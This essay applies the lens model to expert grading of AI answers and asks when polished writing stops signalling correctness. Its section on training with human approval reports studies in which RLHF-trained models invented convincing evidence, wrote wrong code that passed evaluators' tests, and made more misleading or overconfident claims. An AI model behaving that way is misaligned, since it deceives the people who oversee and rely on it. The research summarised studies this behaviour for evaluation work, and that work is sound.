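# Grading AI answers when polished writing no longer signals correctness

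## Cues, correctness and the lens model

In expert grading, people who know a field judge whether answers to questions in that field are correct. Universities have long graded essays and examinations this way, and AI developers now use expert panels to grade what language models write. Graders can rarely verify everything they read, so they judge correctness partly by how an answer looks. This works only as long as the features they look at correlate with correctness. Psychologists have studied such inferences since the 1950s with a method called the lens model.

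A pharmacist on such a panel might have to grade an answer about how to adjust an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The answer is 900 words long, with headings and a numbered plan. It uses terms like "creatinine clearance" and "volume of distribution" in the right places and ends with a definite dose. Recomputing the clearance, checking the dosing tables and reviewing the patient's other drugs would take most of an hour. The pharmacist has ten minutes, so some of the score will have to be based on the answer's visible features.

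The *criterion* is the fact the pharmacist is trying to judge, which here is whether the answer is correct. Someone else, such as a second specialist using reference tables, has to establish it independently of the grader. The criterion also needs to be specified exactly. *Mapping Cues of Perceived Humanness* (De Los Santos, 2026) also applied the lens model to machine-written text, but its criterion was whether a person or a language model had written a paragraph. Authorship doesn't determine whether an answer is correct, so cues to authorship don't directly help the pharmacist.

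A *cue* is any observable feature of an answer that a grader could use to judge its correctness. Length, vocabulary, organization and density of technical terms are *surface cues*, which the pharmacist can see in the wording or layout without checking the content. A *substantive check* is a cue that the grader gets by testing part of the content, for example by recomputing the creatinine clearance. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because an answer with the right clearance can still give the wrong dose.

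*Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion in a given set of answers, and *cue utilization* is how strongly it is related to the grader's scores. Researchers usually express both as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and at 1 or −1 either quantity can be calculated exactly from the other. A negative correlation means that more of one goes with less of the other. Correctness can be included by coding a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the longer answers in a batch are more often correct, length has positive validity there. If the pharmacist gives longer answers higher scores, length has positive utilization, even if the pharmacist would sincerely deny caring about length. This could happen if the pharmacist rewards detail and detailed answers tend to be longer.

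Judges can rely on invalid cues and fail to use valid ones. People who try to tell human from machine writing take first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, but earlier research cited in Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) found these cues invalid. Laubrock's own study found that language models failed to use valid cues when asked whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers based on words and short word sequences separated the two groups well. The models' answers did not, and they often rated the human texts as more likely than the AI texts to come from an AI. A cue with negative validity is as useful as one with positive validity of the same size, provided the judge counts it in the right direction. Because the judges in the study were programs, it is not evidence about human graders, but a human panel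 could make the same kind of error.

### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge the size or distance of an object. They have no direct access to either, but they mostly judge well from cues such as the image on the retina. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits the first idea of the lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik wanted to quantify the idea, which did not interest Heider.

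The lens model can be drawn with the criterion at the far left, the judgment at the far right, and the cues in a column between them. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues, representing the validities, then converge from the cues on the judgment, representing the utilizations, much as a lens gathers light. An arc over the top joins the criterion directly to the judgment. It represents *achievement*, written r_a, which is the grader's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the grader's scores and the criterion.

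Brunswik insisted that the cues are fallible. No single cue guarantees anything about the object, and even the best use of all of them leaves errors. Cues also overlap, so one can replace another that is missing. A grader who cannot follow the pharmacology, for example, may rely on how the answer is organized. The model deliberately treats the judge and the object symmetrically. A judge may do badly because they use the cues poorly or because the cues carry little information, and nobody can tell which by studying the judge alone.

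The older literature uses some of these terms differently. Brunswikians call cue validity "ecological validity", a phrase that other psychologists now use for how lifelike an experiment is. They also call all cues "surface" data, as opposed to the hidden "depth" condition that the judge infers, so the pharmacist's recomputed clearance would count as surface too. Here "surface cue" has the narrower meaning given above.

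In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment by applying it to clinical psychologists. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe the study, ten clinicians each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test served as the criterion. The median achievement was .47. Almost the same design would work for a grading panel, with answers in place of patients, features of the text in place of inkblot factors, and an independently established verdict in place of the IQ test.

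### The lens model equation

An achievement of .47 does not show what went wrong. In 1964 Hammond and several colleagues published ways to split achievement into parts. Tucker's *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964) gave the split the form researchers still use.

It takes a batch of answers and, for each answer, three pieces of information: whether it is correct, how it stands on each cue, and what score the grader gave it. The analyst then runs two regressions. A regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to some target. The first has correctness as its target, and its weights describe how the cues go with being right in this batch. The second has the grader's scores as its target, and its weights describe the grader's policy. Every answer now has a predicted correctness and a predicted score, both computed from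 the same cues, and in each case something is left over that the cues did not predict. The equation ties these pieces together:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

*Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between actual correctness (the criterion) and the correctness predicted from all the cues together. It is a property of the batch of answers, and the grader has no influence on it. If none of the analyst's cues distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, R_e is near zero and no weighting of those cues will help.

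*Consistency*, R_s, is the counterpart on the grader's side and measures how well the cues together predict the grader's scores. A grader who applies one fixed weighting of the cues to every answer has an R_s of 1. The name is slightly misleading because R_s drops both when a grader is erratic, scoring similar answers differently on different days, and when a perfectly steady grader attends to something the analyst left off the list.

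*Matching*, G, is the correlation between predicted correctness and predicted score. It measures how closely the grader's cue weights match the weights that predict correctness in the batch of answers. G depends on the relative sizes and directions of the grader's weights, so marking every answer down by ten points or spreading the scores more widely doesn't change it.

C is the correlation between the part of correctness and the part of the scores that the listed cues miss. Suppose the analyst recorded length, headings and vocabulary, and the pharmacist used the ten minutes to look up the dose. The lookup is not on the list, but it moves the scores toward the truth, and C reflects that agreement. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gives two reasons why C may differ from zero: the analysis omits a variable, or the cues work in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.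 For example, length might help up to a page and hurt after that, and a grader who knows this will agree with the truth in a way that the weighted sum misses.

The two products add up to achievement exactly because each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover that, by construction, is uncorrelated with every cue. Correctness and scores can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their leftovers. When correctness and scores are scaled to have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and correlate at G, which gives the first product. The leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and correlate at C, which gives the second. The equation is therefore an identity that holds for any grader and any batch, whether or not the grader mentally does anything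 like adding up weighted cues.

A grader who relies only on the listed cues, with perfect consistency and perfect matching, therefore achieves exactly R_e. To exceed R_e, scores have to draw on something beyond a weighted sum of those cues. For a grader who relies on surface cues, that chiefly means testing the content.

### What five decades of lens studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 that reported all or nearly all the terms of the equation for 259 task environments, each consisting of a set of judges, a set of cases and a criterion. An environment had on average 19 judges making 88 judgments each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was .55, matching .81, predictability .79, consistency .80 and C .05. These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (*Psychological Bulletin*,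 2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

Putting the averages into the equation gives .81 × .79 × .80, or about .51, for the first part and about .02 for the second. The sum, .53, is close to the observed .55 (the two need not be equal, since a product of averages is not the average of the products). On these figures, a typical judge's achievement comes almost entirely from weighting the visible cues reasonably. This is partly because many of the tasks were laboratory exercises with two or three artificial cues, and because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero where a paper gave no value for it.

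A grading panel will probably do worse than these averages. It has more than three cues to weigh, and mean matching was .71 in environments with more than three cues, compared with .88 in those with two or three. Panel members also usually get no practice trials on the task, and achievement was .44 in the 67 environments without practice trials. Cues in real answers also overlap, since long answers tend to be more detailed and to have headings. Mean matching was .89 where cues did not overlap and .76 where they overlapped heavily. That difference remained significant in the main regression, which controlled for the number of cues and for predictability, but fell just short of significance in a second regression.

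| Source and set of tasks | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all 259 | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
| Same, 67 without learning trials | .44 | .70 | .72 | .77 | .09 |
| Same, 200 with novices | .56 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 |
| Same, 27 with experts | .49 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 |

In the last two rows, matching is .68 for experts and .83 for novices, but the two groups did different tasks. The experts' tasks were less predictable from the listed cues and had a much larger C. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for those two features, initial expertise had no significant effect on achievement or matching, and experts were only more consistent. These results therefore give no reason to think that experts weight cues worse than novices, or that they weight them better, as people tend to assume when they put together an expert panel.

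Expertise does seem to show in C. Replacing judges with regression models of their own scores, which apply the same weights consistently, raised accuracy by an average of .11 for novices and .01 for experts. This is probably because, as Karelaia and Hogarth suggest, experts use knowledge that a weighted sum of cues cannot capture, so the model loses about as much accuracy by omitting that knowledge as it gains by being consistent. The pharmacist who looks up the dose would be an example.

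Achievement also varies widely from task to task, so an average over all fields is a poor forecast for any particular panel. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the patients survived. In another study it lists, four forecasters, two of them students, predicted temperatures with an achievement of .96. The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found average achievement ranging from .22 in psychology to .58 in a mixed group of other professions.

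The 2013 meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, which covers 31 studies with 49 tasks, also corrects for measurement error and some other artifacts of study design. Graders score the same answer slightly differently on a second reading, and the criterion may contain mistakes, as answer keys do. Both pull correlations toward zero. Professionals' judgments correlate at about .78 on average with their own judgments of the same cases on another occasion, so a true correlation of .50 would appear as .44 even with a perfect answer key. The meta-analysis excludes studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn along the way, and it omits C as too small to matter.

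| Kaufmann and colleagues, 49 tasks | r_a | G | R_e | R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for sampling error only | .39 | .63 | .73 | .77 |
| Corrected for measurement error as well | .45 | .77 | .81 | .85 |

The starting value of .39 is well below Karelaia and Hogarth's .55, apparently mostly because it excludes the learning studies; their average without learning trials was .44. After correction, the values were .47 for experts and .46 for students, which agrees with the earlier finding on expertise, though only one of the 31 studies gave experts and students the same tasks. Anyone running a panel should read the corrected row with care, because it estimates how good the judgments would look without noise, and a panel has to work with scores that still contain it.

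### Fixed weights and moving validities

All of these studies predate the present kind of language model or have nothing to do with it, so they cannot settle how well anyone grades machine-written answers. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) restates Brunswik's rule that one may generalize from observations only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. This rule applies to a cue's validity, which is measured on a particular set of answers, so a claim such as "length predicts correctness" is incomplete without a description of those answers.

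A grader's weights are also a generalization, drawn from years of reading what students, colleagues and applicants wrote. Suppose the pharmacist applies those weights unchanged to a batch of machine-written answers in which the cues have different validities. Consistency, R_s, can stay just as high, because the pharmacist is still applying the same policy. If polish no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, predictability falls, and so does the best accuracy anyone can achieve from surface cues. If polish has instead become associated with wrong answers, predictability may not fall, since a cue that reliably marks errors is as informative as one that reliably marks correct work. The whole loss in accuracy then comes from a lower G, which can drop below zero, in which case the first part of the equation pulls the scores away from the truth.

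The pharmacist could not notice any of this from the scores, which would be as orderly as before, and colleagues with the same training would probably agree with them. The question for a panel is how far matching and predictability fall when the cues' validities change but graders keep the weights they learned from human writing.

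## Why polish tracks correctness in human writing and not in AI text

"Polish" here means the surface cues that graders tend to like: rich vocabulary, clear organization, ample length and confident use of technical terms. These cues don't make an answer correct, but in human work they go together with correctness because both come from knowledge and time spent on the answer. A pharmacist who knows kidney dosing well has the right terms at hand, knows which considerations come first, and usually gets the dose right. A pharmacist who spends an hour on the answer has time to check the arithmetic and tidy the paragraphs.

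If polish and correctness are correlated only because both depend on the writer's knowledge, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with knowledge. With invented numbers, if polish correlates with knowledge at .60 and correctness does at .75, polish and correctness correlate at .60 × .75 = .45. If knowledge stops affecting polish, the product drops to zero and polish no longer predicts correctness, however much knowledge still matters for correctness.

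Researchers can seldom observe these causes directly, but in *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured one of them, effort, on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Click records showed how long each applicant spent reading the post and writing. A language model scored proposals for coding jobs from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, applicants who spent longer wrote better-fitting proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job.

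The average proposal took about a minute and a half, so it probably contained little direct evidence of coding skill. Employers still relied on it. A proposal one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Completing a job is different from giving a correct answer, but the quality of a person's writing can indirectly signal either one.

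### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists have long known that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process. They rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before, if it stands out clearly from its background, or if it rhymes. Experimenters usually treat this as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it can be a reasonable way to judge. Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence. For a statement that feels fluent, meaning easy to process:

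p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true)·p(true) / [p(fluent | true)·p(true) + p(fluent | false)·p(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, which leaves p(true | fluent) = p(true). Believing fluent statements is therefore right more often than not as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true. Reber and Unkelbach think this is usually the case. A pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so a particular falsehood should come up less often than the truth. Speakers also mostly say what they believe, as the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality requires. Reber and Unkelbach admit they have little direct evidence on what proportion of the statements people encounter are true.

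This defence of fluency is too weak for grading. If 90% of the statements in a set are true and all are equally fluent, a fluent statement has a 90% chance of being true, the same as before the grader read it. Fluency helps a grader distinguish true statements from false ones only if true statements are more likely to be fluent than false ones are.

Fluency can be strong evidence of truth even when most fluent statements are false, as a reviewer's example shows. Suppose that one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that one in three true statements is fluent, compared with one in a thousand false ones. A fluent statement is then true only about a quarter of the time, but its fluency has raised that probability about 250-fold. A cue like this is far more useful for sorting a batch of answers than one that barely changes the probability, even if most statements with the weaker cue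 are true.

People also seem to learn from what they read whether fluency signals truth. In a 2007 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Unkelbach first showed participants statements whose truth was known, in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants later tended to believe new easy-to-read statements if all the earlier easy ones had been true, and to disbelieve them if all the earlier easy ones had been false. Graders probably learned to trust fluent prose in much the same way, from human writing.

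In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) writes that mathematicians judge how far to trust a paper partly by the quality of its exposition. They also consider whether it uses techniques in standard ways, how it handles edge cases and whether its claims seem plausible. He then imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He argues that because the papers all come from one source, these signals "provide no differentiation", and a mathematician would have to check all 100 to find the bad one.

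Kontorovich also quotes another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, who is less motivated to read machine-written proofs because their source believed only "that what they are writing is plausible". Grice's condition fails here. Neither remark rests on a measurement, and a mathematician might still spot a badly handled edge case in a machine-written paper. But although each of the 100 papers in the example is very likely to be correct, its exposition doesn't make that any more likely.

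The link between polish and correctness can fail in at least four ways in AI-written text, and one batch of answers may show several of them.

### Polish that costs nothing

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that drafts a proposal from the job post in one click, and general chatbots could do the same. Galdin and Silbert found that once proposals became this easy to write, their scores stopped predicting whether a hired applicant would complete the job. Among proposals written with the tool, higher scores were associated with less effort. The median time per application fell from 42 seconds to 26, while the average score rose from 5.16 to 7.50.

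The proposals' scores varied more than before, with the standard deviation rising from 2.96 to 4.63. Employers could still tell proposals apart on this measure, but an applicant no longer had to read the job post carefully to get a high score.

Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied the same tool with a simpler measure, keyword overlap between the cover letter and the job post. Workers whose earlier letters were least tailored gained the most from the tool. After the launch, the correlation of callbacks with tailoring fell by 52%, and their correlation with workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. These are changes in cue utilization, whereas the loss of the link with job completion is a change in validity.

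Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they gave less weight to tailoring even in letters written without it. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. So judges can quickly start giving a signal less weight, at least in a market where everyone has heard that letters have become easy to produce. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most and made letters less informative.

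In these studies a person was still responsible for each text, and some applicants edited the drafts. When a panel grades a model's own answers, the text lacks even that small human effort. The model writes the headings and numbered plan in the 900-word answer about the antibiotic in the same few seconds whether the dose is right or wrong.

### A cue that hardly varies

Polish can also become less useful even if its relation to correctness hasn't changed. If every answer in a batch is almost equally polished, polish varies too little to correlate strongly with correctness. Statisticians call this range restriction and can calculate its effect.

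Put polish and correctness on scales on which each has a standard deviation of 1 in human answers. The slope of the line that predicts correctness from polish is then equal to their correlation, r. Each answer's correctness is r times its polish plus a remainder, and the variance of the remainder (the square of its standard deviation) is 1 − r². Now take a batch with the same slope and the same remainder, in which the standard deviation of polish is only u. Polish contributes r²u² to the variance of correctness, so the total variance is 1 − r² + r²u². The covariance of polish and correctness, which is the slope times the variance of polish, is ru². A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the new one is

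r' = ru² / (u·√(1 − r² + r²u²)) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = .45 and the spread in polish reduced to 40% of its earlier value (u = .40), the numerator is .18 and the denominator is √(.7975 + .0324), or about .91. The correlation falls to about .20. The share of variance in correctness that polish accounts for therefore drops from 20% to about 4%, although the slope is unchanged.

The derivation assumes that the spread of the remainder doesn't change, which is only approximately true when correctness is coded as 0 or 1. The variance of correctness then depends only on the share of correct answers. If that share stays the same, the new correlation is ru, or .18, so the approximation makes little difference here.

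In this case, large differences in polish have become rare, but a given difference means as much as it ever did, so a grader who gives polish its old weight makes no mistake. Correctness becomes less predictable from polish, but the grader's weighting can still match how the two are related. The grader would be wrong to magnify the small differences that remain, for example to spread the marks over the usual range.

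How much the spread shrinks depends on the cue and the model. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* reports standard deviations for several text features in human essays and in essays from two early versions of ChatGPT. The table gives their ratios and shows what a validity of .45 would become if only the spread had changed.

| Feature | Spread relative to human essays, ChatGPT-3 | Spread relative to human essays, ChatGPT-4 | .45 becomes, ChatGPT-3 | .45 becomes, ChatGPT-4 |
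|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | .55 | .88 | .27 | .41 |
| Depth of sentence structure | .95 | .68 | .43 | .32 |
| Linking words such as "however" | .79 | .71 | .37 | .34 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 1.24 | .96 | .53 | .44 |

None of these ratios is as low as .40, and one feature varied more in the machine essays than in the human ones. The newer model's vocabulary also varied almost as much from essay to essay as the human writers' did. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show that range restriction has to be measured separately for each cue. Kontorovich's 100 papers would be the extreme case, in which u is close to zero.

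### Training on human approval

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If raters reward polish because it used to indicate correctness, the model learns to produce polished answers whether or not they are correct.

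Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, with 3 minutes for each and the passage at hand. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each and the option to run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

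| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes for reading both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions.

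The programs show that work can win approval without being polished. After training, the model's programs were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The trained model's wrong programs then often passed every test the evaluators wrote, so training had defeated a real, though weak, check of whether the programs worked.

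These figures became a standard citation, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the experiment when they examined its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received only the first part of the story, which they estimate was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

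They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model with room for it, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the rewarded score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they removed the full story but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still didn't learn to exploit the reward. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

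Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only the version that used general preferences. The first row of the table comes from the other reading version, whose reward model also lacked the story. They looked only briefly at the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

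In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended leaving out the story as realistic, because people with limited time cannot check long references. Their paper had not mentioned this argument, which is doubtful as a description of ordinary RLHF but fits a grading panel with ten minutes per answer fairly well. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when a model can seldom find the right answer and its raters can't check. When both the model and the raters had the story, training made the model more accurate.

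Later work supports the general mechanism but doesn't settle how large the effect is. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small models before and after RLHF aimed at the immediate satisfaction of shoppers in a simulated marketplace. After training, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating, but misleading statements that were literally true increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. On two other sets of prompts, misleading language increased by only about 4% to 10%.

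Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when such training makes a feature of the answers more common. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's agreement with a user's false belief, but the first results hold for any measurable feature, so they cover headings and technical terms too. When training pressure is weak, the change in a feature's frequency is approximately

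β·Cov(feature, reward)

where β is the strength of the training pressure and the covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given before training. If answers with headings earn a higher average reward than answers without them, headings become more common. It makes no difference whether the raters liked the headings themselves or something that came with them.

If an answer either has a feature or lacks it, the covariance between the feature and reward equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where p is the share of answers that have it. For a given difference, p therefore changes fastest when half of the answers have the feature and more slowly as nearly all of them acquire it. By then the feature hardly varies, so training on approval can itself produce range restriction.

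This depends on what the reward measures. Shapira and colleagues contrast human preferences with rewards from unit tests or proof checkers, which can track correctness directly. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. A grader usually doesn't know how much of each kind of training a model has had, so they can't assume either that its polish signals correctness or that it doesn't.

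### Writing that changes with uncertainty

Human experts often write worse when they are unsure. They get vague, leave steps out or stop early, which is partly why polish indicates knowledge. A model's uncertainty may affect its style differently, or hardly at all.

The marketplace experiment by Liang and colleagues shows this for confident assertion. They controlled the model's information about whether a product had a feature the shopper wanted. Before RLHF, the model asserted that the feature was present in 87.5% of cases where its information confirmed the feature, 11.8% where its information ruled it out, and 20.9% where it had no information either way. After RLHF, these rates rose to 97.8%, 67.9% and 84.5%.

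The three kinds of case were equally common, so we can calculate how far a shopper could trust such an assertion. The model's information supported 73% of these assertions before training and 39% afterwards. The correlation between asserting a feature and the feature's known presence fell from .68 to .27. The models' internal probabilities did not deteriorate as much, so the change was mostly in what they asserted.

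That only weakens the cue. For the cue to reverse, the feature has to be more common when the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is certain on half of its questions and gets 90% of them right, and is uncertain on the other half and gets 50% right. It writes long answers to 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, because it adds background and alternatives when no single answer stands out. Then 60% of the long answers are correct, compared with 77% of the short ones, and the correlation between length and correctness is about −.18.

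Uncertainty correlates at .41 with length and at −.44 with correctness, and multiplying the two, as the rule for common causes requires, gives the same figure of −.18. Human writing also has a common cause, but there knowledge raises both polish and correctness, while here uncertainty raises length and lowers correctness. The numbers are again invented, but researchers have found that some models write longer answers when uncertain, and they have found a reversed cue in scientific manuscripts. A grader would do better to ignore length in such a batch than to reward it.

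### Mixed batches

Some panels grade human and machine answers together, often without knowing which is which. Suppose a batch has 100 polished AI answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 plainer human answers, of which 60 are correct. With polish and correctness both coded as 1 or 0, their correlation is

(80 × 40 − 20 × 60) / √(100 × 100 × 140 × 60) ≈ .22

Within the AI set, polish can't help a grader tell right answers from wrong ones, because all 100 are polished, including the 20 wrong ones. Polish correlates with correctness across the whole batch only because the two sources differ. A polished answer probably came from the AI, which happened to be right more often in this batch. An analyst who computed the correlation from the whole batch would conclude that polish is a modest but useful cue.

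A grader who rewards polish here raises the marks of the 20 wrong AI answers and lowers those of the 60 correct human ones. The grader's scores still correlate positively with correctness over the whole batch, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The correlation between polish and correctness also depends on who the human writers are. With the same AI answers but human specialists who got 90 of 100 right, it would be about −.14.

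Polish can also correlate with correctness across a batch with no human answers, even if the two are unrelated within each model's answers. This happens when the batch comes from several models and the stronger ones both write better and make fewer mistakes. The correlation would help a panel choose between the models, but it would not help the pharmacist decide whether a particular answer from one of them gives the right dose.

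## Measuring how well each cue predicts correctness

To find out whether polish still predicts correctness in the answers it grades, a panel needs human and AI answers to the same questions, a check of each answer's correctness that doesn't depend on how it reads, and a record of each answer's cues. It can then compare how strongly each cue correlates with correctness in the human answers and in the AI answers. The graders' own scores aren't needed yet, because they are used to measure how much graders rely on each cue, which is the other side of the lens model.

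### Choosing the criterion

Any mistakes in judging which answers are correct will affect every later number. If the people who judge correctness are swayed by polished writing, polish will seem to predict correctness even where it doesn't.

If an answer can be run, running it is usually the easiest way to check it, but a wrong answer can still pass its tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rechecked 11,041 patches (proposed changes to a program) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. In one problem, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites lower estimates from earlier studies, in which 12.75% of one system's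 patches passed despite being wrong, and 7.8% of the passing patches from three other systems were wrong.

Tests can also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and others pass incomplete work. An earlier OpenAI audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems, but OpenAI had picked problems that one of its models often failed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

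Some tests are reliable. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced programmers rechecked 100 randomly chosen patches that had passed, and the benchmark's developers concluded that passing reliably indicated correctness. Some of those tests came from programming contests, whose organizers write them to catch wrong solutions. *Veritas* (2026) uses test verdicts only for tasks that have passed a set of checks and drops tasks whose own reference solution fails, a precaution any panel could copy.

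Errors in the criterion usually make a cue look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 answers pass a test and 20 of them are wrong, while another 100 fail and are all wrong. The test verdict then correlates with the truth at .82. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to polish, a true correlation of .45 between polish and correctness will be measured as about .37 (.45 × .82). If polished answers are more likely to pass a weak test even when they are wrong, the estimate can be too high.

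Formal proof is stricter because, in mathematics and parts of computer science, a program can check every step of an argument written in a formal language. Translating an ordinary answer into that language can take a lot of work, and the formal statement may differ subtly from the question. The translator may also fix a mistake without noticing, leaving it in the prose that the grader reads.

Checking answers against outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a patient recovered, takes little expert time. But outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck, so a patient can recover even on the wrong dose. Outcomes may also be missing for answers nobody acted on, which are often the ones that looked bad.

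Another option is to plant an error in a correct answer, so that its location is known exactly. Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible wrong versions of correct patches, and three models voted on whether each version behaved differently from the original. Planting errors takes work, because a careless change may leave the answer correct or make the error too obvious. Planted errors are good for testing whether a substantive check or a grader catches mistakes, but they can't measure the validity of surface cues. If an analyst changes only the dose in a polished answer, the right and wrong versions are equally long and well organized, so length and organization have zero validity by construction.

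For many expert questions, only another expert can judge whether an answer is correct. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade machine-written proofs from 0 to 7, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer. They consider expert grading the gold standard but note that it is slow and expensive. On problems with short answers, their automatic grader disagreed with people on only 9 of 800 solutions. A panel can therefore save its adjudicators for questions without a short answer to check against a key.

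Adjudicators don't always agree. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), clinical raters judged the severity of 572 wrong answers and agreed barely more than chance would produce (κ = .02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Severity is a vaguer question than correctness, but a panel should still have two people judge each answer independently and report how often they agree.

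Adjudicators should not know who or what wrote an answer, or what score it received. They should work the problem themselves before reading the answer, then write down any step that is wrong and the evidence against it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers similarly reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. An adjudicator who rejects an answer but can't name an error, or accepts one without recording what they checked, may just be reacting to its style.

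The human and AI answers also need the same criterion for correctness. If professors grade the human answers and software tests the AI answers, a difference in cue validity may come from how the answers were checked. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls the medical version of this problem differential verification, and warns that the bias can go in either direction.

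Even one method may make different errors on different models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that when two models are compared using one shared set of corrections for a language model judge's mistakes, the result can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. If a language model supplies the criterion, the panel therefore has to check a sample of its verdicts separately for each source of answers.

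### When correctness is hard to verify

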